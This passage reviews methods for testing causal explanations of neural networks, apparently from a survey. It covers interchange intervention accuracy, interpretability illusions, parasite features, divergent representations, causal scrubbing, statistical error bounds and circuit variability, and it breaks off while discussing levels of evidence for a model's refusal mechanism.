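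This approach assumes that the network's own encoding is simple by the chosen measure. A penalty might well fail to exclude the re-description of the second circuit, which is also very simple. Researchers must also decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more flexible map, for example when a rotation scores 85% and a two-layer RevNet scores 97%. Researchers who use probes have debated the same question for years, because a complex probe can memorise labels instead of reading them from the network. They have proposed plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

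They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise investigating the trade-off. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers six common objections to the field, but not the one based on this theorem. Potts, who helped develop DAS, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But even with complete access to such a system, a researcher still has to choose the map, and the theorem concerns that choice. Potts comes closest to this problem when he calls in general terms for "really deep theoretical work" on the field's foundations.

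Two other proposals restrict something else. One, by Grant and colleagues, penalises swaps that push activations far from natural ones, which would rule out hidden states such as (−9, −9) in the table. But closeness alone does not block the theorem, because the proof only needs unused activations that give the right answer, and these exist arbitrarily close to natural ones. In the "and" example, (1.01, 1.01) would work as well as (2, 2). A map that relies on such activations would have to separate points that are very close together, so it should at least be harder to learn.

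*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests testing only causal models drawn from linguistic theory, such as rules for how sounds change. This would avoid many pointless searches. But if two linguistic theories predict the same outputs, an unrestricted map can fit both.

### New inputs and control networks

Generalisation is a natural test, because a map that has memorised a table should fail on inputs outside it. The test works only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues tested on swaps they had not used for fitting and still found high IIA scores for untrained networks and for the wrong formula, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem.

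In the main Pythia experiment, the fitting and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the team used different names in each set, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and the rotation scored fairly high. This stricter split therefore distinguished a model that can do the task from one that cannot. However, it did not show that the trained model uses this particular variable, because a flexible map might also generalise for a different procedure that gives the same answers. Repeating the test on the IIT networks, with objects of a new kind, would help to settle whether a map can do this.

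The usual control network, as in the Alpaca study, has the same architecture and random weights. This assumes that the search for an alignment can exploit random weights about as easily as trained ones, which is doubtful for flexible maps, since RevNets fitted the smallest Pythia models better before training than after. The control was still useful in that case because it showed that a perfect score was not evidence that the trained model used the algorithm.

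A related check keeps the network but replaces the task's correct labels with arbitrary ones and repeats the search. Hewitt and Liang introduced this check for probes in 2019, and Arora and colleagues later applied it to interventions on language models. If the score stays high, the search can memorise. The lookup table would fail this check because its last column can hold any answers.

Neither control covers the most important case in practice, where the network solves the task and we want to know how. The IIT experiment suggests a better control, which is to train a network of the same size to follow a rival procedure, then search it for the procedure under study with the same kind of map. If the score is as high as in the original network, the map is too flexible to distinguish the two procedures. On the three-pairs task, RevNets failed this test and rotations passed it. The control is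 hard to apply at scale, since nobody has yet used IIT to make a large language model follow a chosen causal graph.

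## How a swap can succeed through a route the network does not use

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out lookup tables, but a swap along a direction can still mislead. It may change the output by sending information through a path that is inactive when the network runs normally. The causal model then passes the test because the swap activated that path.

### A dead end joined to a silent neuron

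A swap along a direction can work only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and changing the activation along it can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that two unrelated directions can each have one of these properties. A search such as DAS can then combine them into a single direction that has both. The paper calls the result an interpretability illusion.

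Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

- h1 = x, with an output weight of 0
- h2 = 0, with an output weight of 2
- h3 = x, with an output weight of 1

Only h3 carries the input through to the output. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

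We take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. In the plane formed by h1 and h2, the base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (5, 0). We swap along the diagonal (0.707, 0.707). The source's value along it is 0.707 × 5 = 3.54 and the base's is 0.71, so the swap moves the base 2.83 along the diagonal, or 2 along each axis, to (3, 2). Since h3 is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| What we swap | Hidden state (h1, h2, h3) | Output |
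|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal of h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The last two rows give the same output for every pair of inputs, so IIA cannot distinguish the neuron that copies the input from a direction that normally contributes nothing.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the name to avoid came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8, which processes each word separately, sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

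The MLP's last step turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them do not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swaps. In the residual stream, they treated the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read as disconnected.

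The table gives the average fall in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one, and the share of swaps that changed the network's answer. A fall of more than 100% means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
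| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed. Swapping the whole MLP, which includes that direction, even makes the correct answer slightly more likely. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

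When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect a similar direction in most MLPs between a part of the network that produces a signal and a part that uses it. They advise searching in the residual stream, which every signal at that word passes through, and checking more than the final output.

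The finding also matters for editing facts. The ROME method changes the weights of one MLP so that a model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate such edits by changing the activations along one direction. The approximation failed when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer. This helps explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to hold them.

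### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 but rejected the word "illusion". They argue that the test based on disconnected parts would also reject sound explanations. The neuron h3 in the copying network corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into two parts:

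- (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0
- (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can affect the output

When Wu and colleagues swap only the part that can affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the neuron that performs the whole computation looks illusory.

Their figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, although they say it would make the loss even larger. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. However, the misleading diagonal has the same remaining part after rescaling, so it passes too. In a network with a single output number and no later layers, the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones.

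Their broader point still holds. A network's inputs can make its activations vary along dimensions that the next layer ignores. If a direction has a disconnected part, that is a reason to investigate the direction, but it does not prove that the direction is misleading.

They also give a different reading of the copying network. Let u1 = h1 + h2 and u2 = h2 − h1. On ordinary inputs u1 is x and u2 is −x, and the output is

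u1 + u2 + h3 = x − x + x.

Swapping along the diagonal replaces the first x. In these coordinates nothing is dormant, because the network holds two more copies of its input, which cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is possible but think it is unlikely for GPT-2, since strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly. Grant and colleagues, who construct a similar case, also doubt that exact cancellation occurs in practical models. The experiment with random weights seems the best evidence against this reading, because a random MLP has learned no signals to cancel.

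Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the experiments. GPT-2 solves more than 90% of the examples, but swaps along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of its answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They warn that the fall in preference can exaggerate an effect, since going from a probability of 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a fall of about 50%. But GPT-2 starts with the correct name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a fall of 46.7% reduces that to between six and seven times. That is a real change, although anyone who judged the direction by IIA would have rejected it.

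For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so it supports no more than an output-only causal model. The objection is sound, but it leaves open whether a properly trained search would return a misleading direction with a high IIA. The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Geiger helped write both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

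### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider class of misleading variables, some of which do reach a high IIA. A parasite feature combines one direction that separates the inputs into two groups with another that steers the output. The alignment map connects the two directions, which are not connected in the network itself.

Suppose a language model has to continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" or "are", and one of its layers contains two variables, d and s. The value of d is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The value of s determines the verb, which is singular if s is below 0 and plural if it is above. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, and their states (d, s) are (−1, −2) and (1, −2).

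In an absurd causal model, feminine subjects take plural verbs. We align the subject's gender in this model with u1, using the coordinates u1 = d and u2 = s − 2d. The man's coordinates are (−1, 0) and the woman's are (1, −4). Putting the woman's u1 into the man's run gives (1, 0), which converts back to d = 1 and s = 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The network now outputs "are".

The effect of gender on the verb comes from our choice of u2, not from anything in the model. If u2 stays fixed while d rises by 2, s has to rise by 4.

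Neither direction has to be idle, unlike the two neurons in the copying network. The model may use d to choose between "he" and "she", and s is active whenever the subject is plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case.

### When a linear map can create the connection

Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can join the two directions if three conditions hold:

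1. Along one direction, the network's states form two separate groups according to some feature of the input.
2. Along another direction, a large enough change in either direction settles the output.
3. The two directions are not on the same line, and the states within each group are close enough together. The map can then amplify the difference between groups until it changes the output, without also amplifying the differences within a group that far.

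In the example above, the map multiplies a difference in d by 2 and adds the result to s. Any factor above 1 would change the man's verb. If subjects of the same gender differed by up to 0.5 along d, the factor would also have to stay below 4, or swapping one masculine subject for another could change the verb.

Swaps within a group do not change the output, so the causal model passes every swap only if the network already gives the causal model's answers on ordinary inputs. The absurd grammar fails this requirement because the network outputs "is" after "the woman".

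Rotations are safer because they cannot amplify a difference. A general linear map can read a value along one direction and write it along another, but a rotation has to use the same direction for both. In the example, the best rotation, 45°, adds half the difference in d to s. This takes s from −2 to −1, so the verb stays singular. If the two genders were at −5 and 5 along d, the same rotation would take s to 3 and make the verb plural.

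Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but with stricter conditions. The two groups must be separated by more than the threshold for changing the output plus the highest value any state has along the steering direction. The states in each group must also be close together along both directions. A high score with a rotation is therefore better evidence than the same score with a general linear map, though it can still be misleading.

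### Gender and verbs in Pythia

To find parasite features in real models, the team used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates a whole layer and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of these two coordinates.

The first experiment tested the absurd grammar on Pythia-1b with 400 training pairs and 50 held-out pairs. In the best layer, swapping the subject's gender made the intended verb form much more likely relative to the other form, but rotations alone had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied these odds by about 17 on average in its best layer, and a rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may be able to find parasite features too.

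These figures describe a change in odds, so the plural verb may still be less likely than the singular after a swap. When both subjects had the same gender, the researchers counted an unchanged preference as success. A strict test would reject this causal model, because Pythia normally uses a singular verb after "the woman". The experiment shows that a search can connect gender to verb number, though no one familiar with Pythia's ordinary answers would propose that explanation.

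### A "carry one" variable in Llama

The second experiment used a seriously proposed explanation, the carry in two-digit addition from the MIB benchmark. DAS had only partly found this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. A successful swap from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

With the more flexible map, swaps at layer 20 gave the required answer at least 96.6% of the time on held-out examples. Llama also solves more than 99% of these additions, so its answers match the causal model both with and without swaps. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that Llama has a carry variable at that layer.

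The researchers then repeated the search, but required the carry to add or subtract some other number n instead of 10. They tried every n from 1 to 9, and each one also worked at least 96.6% of the time. Llama is very unlikely to add 7 to its answer when there is a carry, so the score for 10 is no evidence that it uses these directions to carry. This control is convincing because it changes only what the variable is supposed to do and keeps the network, the layer and the type of map the same.

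They also removed the two dimensions in which they had found the carry using the map. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a reported variation of 0.13 points. The 0.3-point drop is larger than this variation, but far smaller than one would expect if Llama relied on those dimensions to add.

However, networks can compensate for a missing part. Later layers may take over its function, or another copy of the value may remain. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the removal strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use the two dimensions. They also note that Llama may have a carry variable in a non-linear form. The experiment challenges one proposed location for the variable but does not rule out others.

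A third experiment connected the topic of a review to its sentiment. Llama processed sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the map had to pair entertainment with a positive judgement and food with a negative one. On held-out sentences, swapping the topic made the target word on average about 37 times as likely relative to the other word. Topic and sentiment have no obvious connection, so the result suggests that such pairs of directions are fairly easy to find.

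### Mapping the space around the inputs

To see why these swaps work, the researchers mapped the plane defined by the two coordinates. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed, then marked where the prompts lie when the network runs normally.

In the addition task, prompts with and without a carry form two separate groups, but both lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie in a direction perpendicular to the one that separates the groups. The gender task has the same pattern. Replacing both coordinates moves a prompt from one group to the other without changing its answer. If only one is replaced, the prompt leaves the region that ordinary prompts occupy and enters one where the answer is different.

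As a control, they searched Pythia for a variable it should have, the grammatical number of the subject in prompts such as "The keys next to the counter". Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. Moving a prompt from one group to the other therefore changes the verb, and the same direction can separate the inputs and steer the output.

The position of the groups is probably more informative than the right angle between the directions. A linear map can change angles, so directions that are perpendicular on the map may not be perpendicular in the network. But the map cannot change which output region a prompt belongs to. This diagnosis doesn't require a theory of how Llama adds, but two coordinates are much easier to draw than the hundreds some searches use.

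### States the network never reaches

In the copying network, the swap along the diagonal leads to (3, 2, 1), a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent representations. They measured this divergence for Boundless DAS and two other common ways of changing activations. In every case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain.

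A combination of activations that never occurs naturally is often harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of the value along a direction. Replacing 2 with 5 may create such a combination, but it doesn't change the output, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the direction controls the output.

The harmful cases activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons that take four numbers a, b, c and d:

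- n1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- n2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- n3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the activations of the three neurons add up to more than 0. A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first A state activates only n1, the second activates only n2, and the B states activate none of the neurons, so n3 is inactive in all four states.

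A common way to turn B into A is to add the average difference between the two classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B state this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now n1 and n2 are both 0, but n3 is 0.5, so the network gives the right answer, "A", through a neuron that plays no part in recognising A.

The hidden pathway may have other effects that the test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which depends on n3 and on a value from the context. If the context value is below 0.75, the altered state gives "A" as before. If the value is between 0.75 and 1, the altered state gives "C", although the context alone would not produce that answer. Ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context.

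Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to turn B into A may not care which neuron does it, as long as it works in every relevant context, but a researcher who says the network recognises A in this way has made a false claim. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful from harmless cases, so their remedy tries to reduce all divergence.

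For each swap, the researchers collect ordinary inputs whose variable values match those the swapped state should have. They average the activations for these inputs and add a penalty for swapped states far from that average. On Alpaca's price-range task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a test on artificial data, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. The researchers stress that this makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

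A swap that uses a parasite feature can still produce a natural state. In the gender example, the swap gives the man's sentence the state (1, 2), which the model might also have for "the women". Checking only whether a state can occur would therefore miss the problem. Grant and colleagues' original penalty is stricter, because it compares the state with those of inputs that have the same values in the causal model. Here the subject is singular and feminine, so the penalty compares the state with that of "the woman", which is (1, −2), and should count against the map. Sutter and colleagues did not test this.

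### What counts as a route in use

A direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs is a useful warning sign, but both halves of a parasite feature can be active. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions are causally independent, which they admit is hard to define. They think either of two conditions is usually sufficient. The first is that the two features have no meaningful connection, so a competent model should process them separately. The second is that moving along one direction does not affect where the output changes along the other.

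The lack of a meaningful connection settles the gender example, because English verbs do not agree with gender. But this argument requires knowing what a competent model should do, and it does not help with addition, where the carry should affect the tens digit. In that case, the researchers have to rely on the map of output regions and on their controls.

A more direct approach is to compare the swap with an ordinary change to the input. Changing "man" to "woman" leaves s at −2, whereas the swap raises it to 2. In the copying network, raising x from 1 to 5 leaves the combined contribution of h1 and h2 at 0, whereas swapping along their diagonal raises it to 4. In both cases, the swap has an effect that the input change does not, and one can observe this without already knowing the network's procedure. This comparison is harder with the carry, because the carry cannot change unless at least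 one digit also changes.

The comparison still depends on how one divides the network into parts. In the x − x + x reading of the copying network, raising x from 1 to 5 changes the first term from 1 to 5, just as the swap does, so the diagonal counts as a route the network uses. No measurement can distinguish the two readings, because they describe the same weights in different coordinates.

Makelov and colleagues divide the network into components partly on the basis of experience. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and the researchers think that mixing the two would give more complicated explanations. They concede that if one could freely combine activations from different components, it would be much harder to call the direction in GPT-2's MLP illusory. They also rely on Wang and colleagues' earlier account of the task to decide that the MLP contributes little.

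One can therefore define which routes a network uses without knowing its full mechanism, but only for a given set of inputs and a given division of the network into parts. Researchers who report a successful swap should state both. Researchers could test the available checks on networks trained with strict IIT, whose intended procedures are known. They could search these networks for variables the networks were not trained to have, and count how many of the false discoveries each check detects.

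## What a high score predicts about new inputs

An IIA score is an average over the swaps a researcher chose to run, so it depends on that choice as well as on the network. Suppose a filter blocks a message if it contains a suspicious link and comes from an unknown sender. The causal model has one variable for each condition, V for the link and W for the sender, and outputs "V and W". One message in ten has a suspicious link, half of all messages come from unknown senders, and the two conditions are independent.

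If we draw base and source messages at random, V differs in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the pairs. Swapping V should change the answer only if W is also true in the base, which leaves 9%. Now suppose we have aligned V with neurons that have no effect on the answer. The network answers every ordinary message correctly, so this alignment still passes the other 91% of swaps. The table compares this failure with two others under three ways of choosing pairs.

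| Pairs tested | Swap has no effect | Network never blocks anything | Swap always reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 91% | 95% | 9% |
| V differs in every pair | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| The answer should change in every pair | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A network that used V as the causal model describes would score 100% in every row. Testing only swaps that should change the answer is not enough, as the last column shows. When there are two possible answers, a swap that merely disrupts the network can pass the test by reversing the answer every time.

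If c is the share of swaps that should change the answer, r is the success rate on those, and the network passes all the others, then

IIA = (1 − c) + c × r.

With random pairs, c is 0.09, so an IIA of 95% means that r is only 44%.

### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

A score from a sample is also uncertain, and researchers often make the uncertainty harder to judge by checking results as they come in, stopping when the score seems good enough, or searching for more failures like the ones they have found. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives error bounds that account for these practices.

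The researcher first states a distribution D over inputs and a distribution Π over interventions. If Y is the result of one test, between 0 and 1, the true score is

θ = the average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I from Π.

If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

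of θ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. This bound does not allow repeated checking, because every look at the results is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's simplest method therefore divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, replacing δ with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²). These amounts add up to δ. The margin at 1,000 swaps grows to 9.5 points, but with 95% probability θ stays within the bounds at every n at once, so the researcher can stop at any time.

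A second method usually gives tighter bounds. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value for θ. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the method rules out that candidate. When nearly every swap succeeds, it rules out low values of θ quickly.

Searching for failures changes which swaps the researcher runs. To correct for this, the method draws each intervention from a mixture of Π and a distribution aimed at likely failures, then multiplies the result by

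w = (probability under Π) / (probability under the mixture).

If the search makes a type of swap five times as common, each swap of that type counts one fifth as much. The weighted average still estimates the original θ, as long as the researcher fixes the mixture before seeing the next result. If the failure-seeking part makes up a share α of the mixture, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), so a few results cannot dominate the average.

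Asiaee tested the bounds on a network that reads handwritten digits and on smaller versions of it that each kept some of the 512 neurons in one layer. A swap replaced each kept neuron's activation with probability p. With p = 0.1, the best version with 256 neurons agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,141. With p = 0.5, agreement fell to 69%, and no reduced version reached 90%. The networks were the same in both cases, so a certificate is informative only when Π is reported with it.

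Seeking out failures did not reduce the number of tests needed overall. In one comparison, it took 131 tests to certify what random sampling certified in 64. Even when the aim was to show that a score was low, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the best adaptive version needed 118. In 500 runs of each set-up, including one in which the researcher checked after every ten tests, the bounds contained the true score at least as often as the stated rate.

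The guarantee covers a single score chosen in advance. Someone who tries 20 alignments and reports the best has to divide δ by 20 or test that one on fresh swaps. A search such as DAS compares far more alignments, so fresh swaps are the practical option. Asiaee also stresses that the method measures a score reliably but does not show that the score captures the right causal structure.

### Testing the tests on known systems

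We can test whether a score captures the right structure by applying it to systems whose structure is known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty measures on ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor and a small compiled transformer. Each system comes with a correct high-level explanation and with broken versions of the system or the explanation.

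Measures that compared only outputs, or looked for information inside the system, did not reliably separate the correct explanations from the broken ones. Measures based on interventions did best. The researchers also introduced the causal abstraction error (CAE), which sets variables of the explanation to random values, puts the system in a matching state, and averages the mismatch between their outputs. It also disturbs parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, because the output should not depend on them.

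Six further experiments each contained one subtle error. The table shows which measures gave significantly different scores to the correct and incorrect versions over 100 runs.

| Error | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the prey population | missed | missed | found |
| A backup path acts only when two omitted parts differ | missed | missed | found |
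| An intermediate value is 3x instead of 2x, and a later step compensates | missed | found | found |
| The explanation says m affects y, but it does not | found | found | found |
| The explanation is wrong about a state that no input produces | found | found | found |
| The explanation says m does not affect y, but it does | missed | found | found |

The differences were sometimes large. For the omitted resource, CAE was close to 0 without the extra check and close to 1 with it. For the ideal gas law, CAE was about 0.02 in a thin gas, where the law should hold, and 0.59 in a gas out of equilibrium.

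The first two rows are the most relevant to neural networks, since explanations of networks usually leave out most of their parts. In the third row, which matters less, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. After a swap from source s, both return 2s + 3. In a neural network, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for 6, so 2x and 3x are two labels for the same states.

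The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what a standard swap should give. A standard swap copies only values that some input produces, so it should miss an error about a state that no input produces. It should catch the last error, because swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's. The mismatch suggests that the study's version of IIA differs from the usual one in some detail, so the score of two out of six is weaker evidence against IIA than it looks.

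CAE has had little testing on neural networks, since only one of the ten systems, the compiled transformer, is a neural network. Only two of the ten contain omitted parts that can be disturbed. CAE also needs a full translation between states and values, which researchers built by hand for these systems.

### Replacing everything at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests omitted parts more thoroughly. Its hypothesis specifies which parts of a network are important and what each one represents. If the hypothesis is right, the other parts carry no information that the task needs. The test makes every replacement the hypothesis allows in the same run.

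For the message filter, suppose the hypothesis is that part A holds V and part B holds W. To scrub a run on a message with a suspicious link and an unknown sender, one takes:

1. A's activations from another random message with a suspicious link
2. B's activations from another random message with an unknown sender
3. all other activations that feed into the answer from a random message of any kind.

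If the hypothesis also says how A gets its value, the procedure repeats for the parts that feed into A. The network should still block the message. The final score is the share of the network's performance that remains, where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with shuffled labels.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. One set of claims about the transformer recovered 88% of its performance and another recovered 84%, but the combined hypothesis recovered only 72%. Testing the combined hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researchers also studied how a two-layer language model does induction, which means predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The simplest account recovered 35% of the performance, and adding pathways it had left out raised this to 86%.

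Scrubbing catches some errors that single swaps miss. If several neurons each hold a copy of x, swapping one of them may change nothing. If a hypothesis leaves out all the copies, scrubbing replaces them all at once with values from the same random input, which exposes the omission when that input has a different x.

Swapping can also expose errors that scrubbing misses. In the earlier network for 3x + 2, two omitted neurons held x and −x and cancelled out. Scrubbing takes both values from the same random input, so they still cancel, but swapping only one of them exposes the problem. Scrubbing also makes only replacements that should preserve the answer, so it never tests whether changing a variable changes the output. If a hypothesis lists an idle neuron as important, scrubbing will not detect the error, but a swap will show that the neuron has no effect.

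A high recovered score can also hide an omission because the effects of different omissions can cancel out. Some networks use a rule of thumb and have a second mechanism that suppresses the rule when it does not apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, this mechanism only lowers performance. A hypothesis that leaves it out can therefore recover too much performance on those inputs, which makes up for other missing parts.

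Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network larger than a toy model. A commenter replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test. A low score is evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but a run assembled from dozens of inputs may also fail because it puts the network in a state it has never been in.

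### Different circuits, same mechanism

When researchers repeat an analysis on new inputs, they often find a different circuit, but the network may still be using the same procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text. They used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

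The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal states between runs on rare and common words also worked, which is the most direct evidence that these states play the same role in both.

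Repeated searches on the same kind of words also gave different circuits. The search apparently picks one of several sets of connections that can perform the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. In the six models where direct tests had confirmed separate mechanisms, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

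The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, not only the connections the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Their negative result is also limited, because their tests could miss very small advantages and did not cover differences between word positions or between features within one part of the model.

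### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If a model answers correctly because it computes a certain variable, a failure to compute that variable on a new input should be a warning sign. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the price-range task, the "John and Mary" task, factual questions from RAVEL, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and UnlearnHP, a test of instruction following.

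Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses a variable that DAS has already located. It takes the variable's value from the new input and inserts it into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. In the "John and Mary" task, the variable encodes whether the answer is the first or second name. If the inserted value makes the model pick the name in the position it encodes across many prompts, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

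The researchers then changed the inputs without changing the task. They measured how well each method predicted correctness by the probability that it scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence, at the best of the settings tried, and with a probe trained on the last word of the prompt to predict correctness.

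| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| "John and Mary", new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
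| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, where confidence did slightly better on MMLU and the last-word probe did better on price ranges.

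This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because counterfactual simulation also uses a different method, with several extra runs per prediction. A fairer test trains the same kind of probe at different locations. Averaged over the ten changes, probes scored 0.78 at the causal variables, 0.71 at the last word and 0.68 in the activations left over after removing the variables. The location therefore matters, but it accounts for only part of the gain. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, probes at the causal variables and at the last word scored almost the same.

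Locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, until IIA came close to 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A model can therefore have a near-perfect score for an early variable and still make frequent errors in later steps.

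### From tested inputs to different ones

How far a score reaches also depends on the kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues use the three levels of evidence described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** a probe can predict refusal from a layer, which shows only that the information is there.
- **Intervention:** changing the layer changes how often the model refuses. This holds under the tested conditions, but does not show that the layer is the only mechanism or that the change will work against new attacks.
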